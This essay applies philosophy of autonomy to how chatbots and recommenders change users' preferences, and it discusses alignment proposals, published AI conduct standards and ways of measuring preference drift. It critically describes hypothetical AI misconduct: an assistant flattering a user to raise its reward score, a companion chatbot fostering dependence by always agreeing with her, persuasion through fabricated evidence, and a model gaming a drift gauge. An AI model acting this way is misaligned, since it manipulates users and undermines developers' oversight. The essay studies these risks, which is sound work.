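A *legitimate preference change* is one that happens in a way that gives no reason to discount the resulting preference. By this definition, an AI system could cause one. If a company has to publish its rule for discounting preferences, the rule shouldn't discount every preference that AI caused, because that would exclude the customers' wish to have their data deleted. A better rule might consider how AI changed people's minds.

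Colburn (2015) explains in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* why it is a mistake to distrust every preference that someone else caused. Other people have influenced nearly everything we want. If you lend me a CD to get me hooked on Handel and it works, there is nothing wrong with my wanting to hear more. A rule that distrusts only preferences caused by others would also be too lenient, since it would approve of an addiction that someone picked up without anyone else's help. A rule that distrusts only preferences caused by AI has the same problems. It would reject a taste for chess if a chatbot had taught the game, and accept a craving for slot machines if no AI had caused it.

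People also have preferences about how they come to want things. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these "preference-change preferences". Someone might be glad to become a jazz fan but hate the idea of being tricked into it.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI safety, uses jazz to show why it matters how a preference changes. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommender starts offering videos about it, and within a few weeks is obsessed.

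All three end up loving the same music, so something else must make Elsa's case worse. Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination, which covers how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct the process.

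Finley's case is mixed. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, the recommender probably did more to earn its owner money than to satisfy Finley's curiosity, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody treated Finley the way the cult treated Elsa.

It seems harsh to fault Finley for lacking an original plan. Colburn mentions someone who wants to climb Ben Nevis from the moment they first see it, and many good things enter people's lives this way. The ability to stop is a more useful test, though it has exceptions too. A heavy drinker might book a month at a remote clinic because it is hard to leave. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and plans to try it on harder cases from parenting and education.

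### Desires about desires

Philosophers have long discussed similar cases as questions of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them in light of higher-order desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) but also want to be rid of the craving (a second-order desire).

Reflection is little help if someone has tampered with it, so Dworkin also required *procedural independence*. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) quotes him explaining that this means distinguishing influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Dworkin listed hypnosis, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence among those that subvert them, but admitted that he had no general rule. His list is enough to condemn what the cult did to Elsa, but it doesn't help with Finley's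 case.

Marilyn Friedman objected to trusting higher-order desires. She described a woman raised to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Dworkin's theory seems to favour the wish to be obedient, because it is the higher-order one. But her upbringing instilled that wish, and her reluctance to do the dishes may be more truly her own.

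Something similar could happen to a man who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year and now thinks that needing other people is a weakness. When he sees a photo of his old friends at dinner, he feels a pang and wishes he didn't. If a developer asked for his considered opinion, he would say he was content. Friedman's objection is a reason to take the pang seriously as well as the stated opinion.

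Still, first-order desires aren't always the ones to trust, as the smoker example shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Friedman later accepted that a woman can autonomously choose a subservient role if it reflects what she most deeply cares about, though she would be less autonomous than a woman who rejected such norms. We have to ask where higher-order desires came from, too, to know how much weight they deserve.

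### Would you mind how you came to want it?

In John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes two further conditions. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

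Christman later changed the test to whether people would feel *alienated* from a desire if they reflected on its history, meaning that they would judge it badly or have a negative emotional reaction to it. Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cheesecake. If she learned that a hypnotist had planted the desire, she might well feel alienated from it. She would be much less likely to feel that way if the desire came from walking past a bakery.

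A thorough cult could defeat this test by teaching Elsa to admire its methods. Christman saw this danger in a similar proposal by Robert Young, who asked whether people still identify with a desire after learning what produced it. They would if the conditioning was strong enough, which is one reason Christman includes a condition about self-reflection. But Killmister points out that Christman never fully explains this condition. Christman's examples of what violates it include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and "manipulation", which is left undefined, so anyone using the test to identify manipulation would already need to know what manipulation is.

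A list of banned techniques wouldn't separate legitimate preference change from manipulation. Christman argues that for any process we might ban, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. For instance, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make them find cigarettes disgusting. If it works, hypnosis will have given the smoker the disgust they asked for.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

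Colburn proposes that hypnosis and subliminal messages are both *covert*, meaning that they explain a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about them.

In a famous but invented story, a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and people leave their seats wanting ice cream. Suppose someone then tells them about the advertisements. Colburn describes three possible outcomes:

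- The desire goes away.
- The desire remains because the person has other reasons for it, such as enjoying ice cream, so the advertisements are no longer what explains it.
- The desire remains, but the person disowns it, and it becomes an unwanted craving.

In none of these cases does the person sincerely want ice cream just because of the advertisements and know it.

This kind of influence has to go unnoticed to work, which distinguishes it from the many harmless influences that merely happen to go unnoticed. Someone might want to climb Ben Nevis because of a photograph they have forgotten. If a friend reminded them of it, they would probably still want to go. Colburn contrasts this with the philosopher Roger Crisp's example of advertisements that link a brand of cosmetics with an unconscious desire for adventure. If the company openly told adventurous people to buy its make-up, they would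 find the suggestion ridiculous.

Colburn thinks covert influence is bad because it deprives people of their usual authority over their own reasons. If I say I want to learn the piano because I love piano music, an observer who knew everything about me would normally give the same explanation. But if advertisements have covertly made a cinemagoer want ice cream, he will say it looks delicious, while the observer would point to the advertisements. The influence is also covert when a fox decides that grapes he can't reach are sour, since he could hardly go on thinking so if he knew that being unable to reach them was his only reason.

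The test misses threats, guilt trips and habit, which work on people who know what is happening to them. Franklin and colleagues read Colburn's argument as ruling out induced addiction, but many people know how they became addicted. In 2011, Colburn claimed only that people need to be free of covert influence to be independent, and left open whether they need anything else. The 2015 chapter makes a stronger claim, which is harder to defend, that every preference without a covert explanation is authentic.

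### Argued out of a conspiracy theory

Suppose a chatbot uses accurate evidence to persuade Bob that his conspiracy theories are false. He stops wanting to watch videos about them, so the chatbot has changed his preferences by changing his beliefs.

This can happen to real people. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) follows up 2024 experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. The effects on belief were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. But the researchers had told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI system. If the persuasion worked only because people didn't realise the AI was trying to change their minds, it would fail Colburn's test.

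The new study tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 American believers talked to GPT-4. The researchers warned one group that the AI would try to change their minds and told another to expect a debate. For other groups, they instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade, or to keep its answers short. None of these changes made the conversations much less effective. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, even a single tailored message worked.

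Of the changes tested, only telling the AI to persuade people without evidence or arguments substantially weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people the theory was false. So rapport and the AI's word can't explain most of the original effect, and neither can people's ignorance of the AI's purpose. The researchers planned group sizes that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so the warning may have reduced the AI's influence somewhat without their noticing.

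Bob's change of mind therefore passes Colburn's test. He can cite the evidence as his reason for giving up the theory, and an observer would give the same reason. The change also seems to meet Dworkin's standard, because the chatbot gave him something to evaluate critically.

Ammann's account applies less clearly to Bob. He could have closed the chat at any point, but he didn't want to lose his beliefs, whereas Daniel wanted to appreciate jazz. If self-determination required people to seek out a change, an argument could hardly ever change someone's mind legitimately.

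Christman's original test has a similar problem. Bob may have disputed every message before he gave in, so on a literal reading of the test, he resisted the development of his new view. Christman wrote mainly about desires and left open whether the model applies to beliefs. It fits beliefs badly, because good evidence often convinces people of things they would rather not believe. The later test of alienation works better here, because Bob might look back on his old views with embarrassment but would have little reason to disown the new ones, since evidence had led him to them.

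All this assumes that the evidence is accurate. Costello and colleagues did not test a version told to invent facts, but if people respond to specific, relevant evidence, a convincing fabrication could presumably move them too. Bob would think evidence had changed his mind, without knowing that a chatbot had made it up. That influence would be covert, since his belief would lose its support as soon as he found out. Warning him that the chatbot was meant to persuade him wouldn't help much, because he still couldn't tell which of its claims were false. A developer would have to check the claims directly, because Bob's feelings about the conversation wouldn't show whether they were true.

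### Months of pleasant evenings

Hana, another imaginary user, starts talking to a chatbot after work. She enjoys their conversations, and six months later she would rather tell it about her day than call a friend. The chatbot hasn't lied to her or discouraged her from seeing anyone. In the emotional-support studies, a month of personal conversations shifted some people slightly in this direction.

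By Ammann's standard, Hana seems to be in control, because she chose every conversation and can delete the app tonight. But her ability to change course may have shrunk without her noticing. Friends who haven't heard from her for six months may have stopped inviting her, which would make going back to them harder than in the first week. A developer that checked only whether she could delete the app would miss this.

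Nothing on Dworkin's list of bad influences resembles Hana's evenings with the chatbot. It didn't subvert her capacity to reflect, though it gave her few occasions to use that capacity. If she now says she doesn't want to need people, Friedman's objection applies, and it would be worth finding out whether she also misses them.

Whether Hana would have resisted if she had paid attention to what was happening depends on how it is described. It is true that she had 180 enjoyable conversations, and she would probably be happy with that description. It might also be true that the company trained the chatbot to be someone people want to come back to, and that the chatbot took her side in every disagreement she described. She might feel differently about that. Christman's test requires a person to consider the history of a preference, but any history leaves things out, and whoever writes it can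 influence the person's answer.

Under Colburn's test, the result depends on why she prefers the chatbot. If she has got used to it, her preference doesn't depend on her not knowing the reason for it. She can say "it's a habit, and I like it", as someone might about a favourite café. But suppose she prefers it because she thinks it understands her better than her friends do, and she thinks so only because it always agrees with her. Once she learned this, it could no longer explain her preference. She might lose interest in the chatbot, find other reasons to like it, or go on wanting it and wish she didn't.

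At least two versions of Hana could give a chatbot identical ratings. One of them may have a legitimate preference even if it isn't good for her. Many philosophers accept this because they think autonomy depends on how people form their preferences, not on what they prefer. A friend could still tell her she is making a mistake.

### What if AI has shaped the judge?

All these tests eventually rely on somebody's judgement, and AI may have shaped that too. If we ask Hana whether she minds how she came to prefer the chatbot, she might answer with ideas about friendship that she got from it. The researchers who decide what counts as manipulation use chatbots as well.

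The problem is older than AI. The philosopher Paul Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorb them. If we question her desire to look a certain way, and then the standards by which she approves of that desire, we seem to need further standards to judge those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as a threat of infinite regress. The usual response is to add conditions on how she reflects on her desires, such as a suitable history or freedom from distortion, but someone still has to apply those conditions.

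One reply is that influence is rarely total. Killmister argues that someone indoctrinated with one set of norms can still examine them using her other beliefs and values. Hana could ask how her evenings fit with the kind of sister she wants to be, or with what she admired in her grandmother. This kind of examination works well if AI's effects are limited, and experiments so far have mostly found changes in attitudes to AI itself. It would work less well for someone who had taken every sort of problem to the same chatbot since age eight.

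Killmister thinks that if all of a person's values came from indoctrination, we should accept that those values now make up the person's self. The alternative is to believe in a "true" self hidden underneath, untouched by society. A theory of autonomy may still add further conditions. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, similarly argues that bringing up a child creates someone capable of autonomy. The child doesn't choose her first values, but she needs some values to govern herself.

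This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI influence is disqualifying in itself, but it is less reassuring about deliberate manipulation. Christman notes that a manipulator could shape a whole life into a perfectly coherent one, and it is uncomfortable to say that the manipulation stops mattering once it is complete. An upbringing also usually leaves the child able to argue with her parents, while a company may have no interest in its customers becoming able to argue with it.

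Mele tries to avoid the regress by looking at facts outside the person's head. In his example, as Killmister recounts it, Ann is a philosopher who works all hours because she loves it, and Beth is a philosopher who prefers a balanced life. Their dean secretly has Beth's brain altered until her values match Ann's. The two now have the same psychology, so questioning Beth couldn't reveal the difference. Mele thinks Beth isn't autonomous, because the new values bypassed her capacity for self-control, she can't practically get rid of them, she didn't arrange the procedure, and none of her earlier values supported them.

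An outsider can check much of this without relying on Beth's opinion. Killmister objects that Mele's conditions would also condemn much of early childhood education. Children learn to respect evidence before they can reason about whether they should, and as adults they can't simply drop the habit. The objection is weaker for Bob and Hana, who could already think for themselves when they first used a chatbot. It would be stronger for children who learn to reason from an AI tutor.

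The regress also doesn't affect some useful facts, because they don't depend on what anybody has come to value. These include whether a chatbot's evidence was accurate, what the company rewarded in training, and whether users who tried to leave could do so. People still have to decide what to make of those facts, and AI may have influenced how they do so. But if possible AI influence were enough to disqualify a judgement, it would also disqualify a chatbot user's judgement that AI influence is worrying.

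### What a developer could observe

A developer can't inspect people's reasons directly, but it can tell them the truth about the AI and see how they respond. It could do this before the influence begins, as Costello and colleagues did when they warned people about the AI's purpose. Suppose a company told a random half of its new users that it had trained its chatbot to seem fond of them. If the chatbot won over the uninformed users but not the informed ones, its influence would be covert in Colburn's sense.

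The company could also wait until people have formed a preference, then tell them how it arose. It could randomly split people who have used a warm chatbot for six months into two groups. One group would read a short account of how the company trained the warmth and what it seems to do to people. The other would read an equally long note about how the chatbot formats its answers, to control for the effect of reading something. Both groups would then choose between warmer and cooler answers.

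If 60% of the uninformed group and 54% of the informed group picked the warmer answer, the reward model's formula would give warmth 0.41 points for the first group and 0.16 for the second. About three fifths of the measured preference would disappear once people knew where it came from. The company would need around 1,430 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting this difference.

That would be a good reason to give warmth less weight, and doing so would hardly be paternalistic, because the users themselves would have changed their answers when they learned more. If the preference survived, the company would have learned less, because the preference could be legitimate, people could be defending their earlier choices to appear consistent, or the conditioning could be as strong as Elsa's.

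People's reactions may depend heavily on how the account is worded. "We made it friendly" and "we designed it to keep you hooked" could describe the same training, and the second might put people off a harmless feature. The company could test its own account alongside one written by a critic. If a preference weakened even under the company's own wording, the company would have difficulty defending that preference.

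A developer could also ask users, before they start using a chatbot, which kinds of influence they would accept. Someone might agree to let it broaden their taste in music but not to let it make them lonelier when it is switched off. That chatbot would not yet have influenced their answers, though others might have. But users would be guessing about an experience they hadn't had, so their objections would work better as reasons to investigate than as vetoes.

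Reversibility is hard to measure. If people's liking for warm answers fades after a month without the chatbot, it was probably a habit, but people are entitled to their habits, and a well-founded love of jazz might also fade if someone stopped listening. Ammann's account suggests looking at whether people can change course when they want to. The company could find users who say they would like to talk to the chatbot less and check how many have done so a month later. If most of them manage it, other users who keep coming back are more likely to be doing so by choice. If most of them fail, the chatbot may be producing the unwanted cravings that Colburn describes, and these users' thumbs-up ratings are poor evidence of what they want.

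## Standards for AI conduct in place of a preference baseline

Some researchers think developers should start from the problems AI causes people and train it to meet standards of conduct that treat people's preferences as only one consideration. For example, if most people who want to use a chatbot less can't, the company has a reason to change it, whichever preference baseline it favours. The company can see this problem without working out what people would want in a world without AI.

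### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach *preferentist*. It treats people's choices as a record of what they value, turns that into a score, and counts an AI system as aligned if the system raises the score. They object that people form their preferences from reasons and values, which the score leaves out. Ben may pick the sympathetic answer about his boiler because it cheers him up, or because he takes sympathy as a sign that the chatbot has thought hard about his problem. The reward model records a win for Answer A in both cases, though learning how the developer produced the sympathy would undermine only the second reason.

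They think learning a score from people's choices suits narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another on a single scale. They think it suits a general assistant badly because people's preferences change over time and differ between settings, which makes it unclear what being aligned with a person means.

Their alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role, which for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the standards should help negotiate them. Standards can differ between roles, since people go to a tutor to be changed but hardly anyone wants that from a shop's chatbot. Rules that compare a system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing had trouble with this difference.

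A good assistant usually does what people ask, so preferences still matter. But developers would ask raters which answer a good assistant would give, rather than which answer they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with preferences all things considered. If a developer asked Ben which answer a good housing adviser would give, he might choose the plain paragraph even though he enjoys the sympathetic list more. In practice, the two questions may produce similar data. In the driving-game experiments, changing the question had less effect than the other methods.

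The proposal handles the second version of Alice's story well, in which her assistant soothes her worries about her health because that raises its score. A human assistant who did this to keep a client happy would be doing the job badly from the first day, before the client's preferences had changed. We can say so without deciding whether the earlier or the later Alice has authority, and it remains true even if she ends up content.

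The standard of a good assistant works less well in the first version, where Alice asks the assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. One good assistant might remind her of what she said and then place the order, while another might hold out until the next day because she had hired it to be strict. Both responses fit the standard, so someone has to write a more specific norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one claim.

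### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran still treat preferences as central. In their approach, *constructive alignment*, developers accept that AI will influence what people want and try to govern how it does so. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values.

Their model resembles the DR-MDP but separates some things that it combined. At each step t there is:

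- a state of the world, xₜ
- the person's preferences, θₜ, in all their layers
- the person's beliefs about the world, bₜ
- the AI's action, aₜ
- the interaction structure, mₜ, meaning how the system presents information, frames options or asks for feedback.

All five affect what the world, the preferences and the beliefs will be at the next step:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Separating a from m distinguishes what the AI has learned to do from what its designers decided. If Hana opens her chatbot every evening because the app reminds her at six, retraining the model won't stop the reminders. Separating beliefs from preferences makes it possible to treat Bob, who has false beliefs, differently from someone who has simply come to like jazz.

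The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period. Nobody can observe this directly, so the system has to work from an estimate. Five conditions limit how it may pursue the estimate:

- *Inner coherence.* The layers of preference should not stay in conflict. If D measures their disagreement at each step, the sum of γᵗ × D(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) must stay below a set tolerance. A γ below 1 makes distant conflicts count for less.
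- *Reflective endorsement.* The person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end, should not wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- *Bounded influence.* This is the cap on how far preferences may move from a baseline, with a second cap on the distance at each step.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The person's factual errors should not be expected to grow, if those errors affect what they want.
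- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran describe this condition in words and give no formula for it.

Some of these conditions fail badly when used alone. The contented Alice passes the test of reflective endorsement because she approves of her assistant's work in hindsight. The formula for inner coherence could even favour what the assistant did. Alice at first wanted burgers and also valued her health, and the assistant ended that conflict by wearing down her concern for her health. Kanwal and Tran want a person to do the opposite and revise a lower goal to fit a deeper commitment, but the formula measures only how much the layers disagree, not which one changed.

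The conditions work better in combination. Epistemic integrity would rule out the assistant if it gave Alice a false idea of how her diet was affecting her, and bounded influence would rule it out if it changed her too quickly. An assistant that soothed her slowly, with true but selective facts, might still meet the conditions.

The measure of influence also misses changes that cancel out on average, because it compares expected preferences. If a system is equally likely to raise or lower someone's taste for warmth by 20 points, its measured influence is zero, even though it is certain to shift that taste by 20 points.

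Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, so it might be minimal intervention in one and a human tutor in another. This approach is close to asking what a good person in the role would do. They admit that a baseline of non-intervention fails when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They don't settle how to measure the distances, where to set the tolerances or how to estimate people's errors.

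Nobody has tested the model. Kanwal and Tran's paper, published in the proceedings of a workshop in February 2026, contains no experiment or simulation, and they call the mathematics a sketch. The closest evidence is their earlier research on students, whose preferences about education rested partly on mistaken theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories. That supports including beliefs in the model but doesn't show that an AI system could estimate them or stay within the limits. One suggestion, stricter requirements for systems with more influence, is usable now. A companion app that remembers years of conversation would then face more scrutiny than a tool that translates menus.

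### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The largest developers already write standards of conduct. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is fairly close to the idea of standards for a role.

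In a passage on users' long-term interests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against optimising for immediate approval and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI lets the model use a guess about someone's considered preferences to choose what to mention, but not to overrule that person.

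The Spec also covers a case very like Alice's. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask whether they want to make an exception and place the order if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. OpenAI therefore lets the user's present choice override their earlier instruction after a reminder. In thezvi's view, users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making a rule hard to undo.

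The published rules on manipulation deal mainly with hidden slant. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) reports that a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. The user can ask for a partisan account, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. In March 2026 OpenAI also described a commitment never to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose. On dependence, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of that commitment depends largely on who decides which time counts as beneficial.

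Anthropic's document is more direct about dependence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. By this standard, Hana's chatbot could fall short by never taking an interest in whether she had friends, even if it never lied to her or discouraged her from seeing anyone.

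Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. They list manipulation, flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as things people commonly regard as corrosive. They also describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. They mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, because training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. A model that learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, might come to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

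The two companies differ in how far they trust a model to predict people's considered opinions. Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude has to estimate whether they would. OpenAI would have the model raise the relevant facts and let the user reflect on them. Hana might prefer OpenAI's approach if she dislikes other people's theories about her, or Anthropic's if she would never have thought to reflect.

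These rules govern what a model does in a conversation, not which ratings a developer trains on, so they leave much of the original question open. In the October revision, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that style should suit each user, and that users' feedback and the context are the evidence of what suits them. Its target for style is therefore close to current preferences. But warmth is partly a matter of style, and experiments give developers more reason to be careful with current preferences on warmth than on any other trait.

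A written standard also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model things that conflict with the Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. A developer could have a rule against flattery but train the model with a reward signal that teaches it, and the reward signal might have more effect. Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's constitution gives little detail about how the company uses it in training.

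### Less exposed raters as a gauge

A company that trains its models to meet a standard still needs to know whether its products are changing the people who rate them. Ratings from people less exposed to those products, or from earlier dates, can help even if they make a poor training target. The company would use them to notice that preferences had drifted and to decide when to investigate.

An AI developer could start with a fixed set of answer pairs that have the same content but differ in one trait, such as warmth, and keep them out of training. Every year it would show the pairs to regular users and to people who haven't used its products for at least six months. It would say in advance how much the gap between the two groups' preferences would have to widen to start an inquiry.

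The figures in this example are invented. Each year the company recruits 4,000 new people for each group, and each person judges one pair.

| Share choosing the warmer answer | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 55% | 61% |
| Less exposed people | 53% | 54% |
| Gap | 2 points | 7 points |

The gap has widened by 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If the company had set its threshold at 4 points, it would now investigate. The value of warmth, calculated with the reward model's formula, rose from 0.20 to 0.45 points among regular users but only from 0.12 to 0.16 among the others. The calculation resembles Kanwal and Tran's distance from a baseline, but it uses real people instead of a prediction.

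With these numbers, chance alone would push a single trait past the threshold about 0.5% of the time. A company that tracked 20 traits would therefore get at least one false alarm about one year in ten, so it should repeat a surprising measurement before acting on it.

Tracking the gap between the two groups over time is more useful than comparing them once, because it helps rule out explanations based on how the groups already differed. If less exposed people are older or write less, that may explain why the groups differed in the first year, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gap grew.

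The gauge can still mislead. Suppose nobody's taste changed, but a tenth of users left during the year, all of whom preferred the cooler answers. At the start, 55 of every 100 users liked the warmer answer. All 55 are among the 90 who remain, so their share is now 61%, as in the table. The company could rule this out by following the same people from year to year. It could also create the less exposed group itself by paying randomly chosen users to stop for a while. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment of this sort from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

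A change that affects both groups equally will not show up in the gap between them. If users spread a taste for warm writing to their friends and colleagues, the less exposed group's preferences will shift too, and the gap will understate the change. If raters judged some of the pairs before the product launched, the company can compare the share who chose the warmer answer then with this year's share. That comparison will also reflect every other change since the launch, including changes in who does the rating and how the page looks.

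Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the drift was good. To find out, the company could tell some users how it had produced the warmth and see whether they still wanted it.

This limited role makes mistakes less harmful. If the less exposed group is unusual in some way that the company has missed, using its ratings as a gauge leads to a few weeks of unnecessary investigation. Using them as a training target would let the group's peculiar tastes affect every answer that the next model gives. The gauge also stops working if anyone trains a model to keep the gap small. A chatbot rewarded for that might learn to keep people's tastes from changing, even in ways they might have welcomed, and the small gap would be mistaken for a good result.

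### Who writes the standards and who applies them

One objection to written standards is that AI influences their authors too. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the constitution's authors. Including ordinary users as authors wouldn't remove the problem, because their ideas about proper conduct can shift quickly. In the Google DeepMind study, people who used a chatbot for five days became more willing to say that seeking care or friendship from one is acceptable. Users negotiating a standard for companion chatbots might approve of things they would have rejected a year earlier.

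But AI influence on a standard is in some ways easier to see and contest than influence on ratings. A company can train a reward model on a million thumbs-up ratings without anyone noticing what has changed, whereas a standard changes only when someone edits it. OpenAI keeps a public log of its edits to the Model Spec. A standard can also give reasons for a clause, which critics can challenge regardless of what led the author to write it. The company could use the gauge here too, by asking people less exposed to AI what they think of a draft.

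Some standards are also much older than chatbots. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948, so chatbots could not have influenced it. It would help with questions about privacy or discrimination, but not with deciding how sympathetic an answer about a boiler should be. Professional norms cover more situations, since doctors, teachers and secretaries have long had to think about clients who become too attached to them. However, those norms were not developed for serving hundreds of millions of people at once.

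A more serious objection is that standards give power to whoever writes them. OpenAI says any employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The public can send comments, and the company says it is investing in ways to collect them, but this is only consultation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a negotiated agreement. Anthropic supplements its constitution with more specific guidelines, and Shany finds their sources unclear. He also thinks the constitution avoids addressing the possibility that Claude's loyalty to Anthropic will conflict with the public's need to trust it.

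A defender of standards can reply that companies already have this power. A company that trains on ratings chooses the raters, the questions and the weight each answer gets, and usually publishes none of these choices. A published standard at least lets outsiders see one of the company's choices and complain about it. This is a good argument for publishing standards, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because users whose ratings count for less still lose some influence over the chatbot. They would need something in return, such as a say in the standard.

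Standards also need interpreting in each new situation, and reasonable people will disagree about what a good assistant would do, or what Hana would endorse on reflection. Examples can help, but thezvi criticises many of the new ones in the Model Spec because their answers are too obvious to teach anyone what to do in a hard case. Choosing a baseline takes judgement as well, since someone has to pick the date or the imaginary world, but once chosen, the baseline yields ratings that a company can train on directly.

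AI increasingly does that interpreting. Claude ranks possible responses by the constitution, so if it misunderstands a clause, its mistake can enter the next model's training. OpenAI has released test scenarios, partly to check whether its models interpret the Spec as intended. It also compares the Spec to a written constitution that needs case law, because no text anticipates every dispute. A company could build such case law itself. When its human reviewers and its AI judge disagree about whether a chatbot kept Hana company or made her dependent on it, the company could publish an anonymised account of the case, its decision and its reasons.
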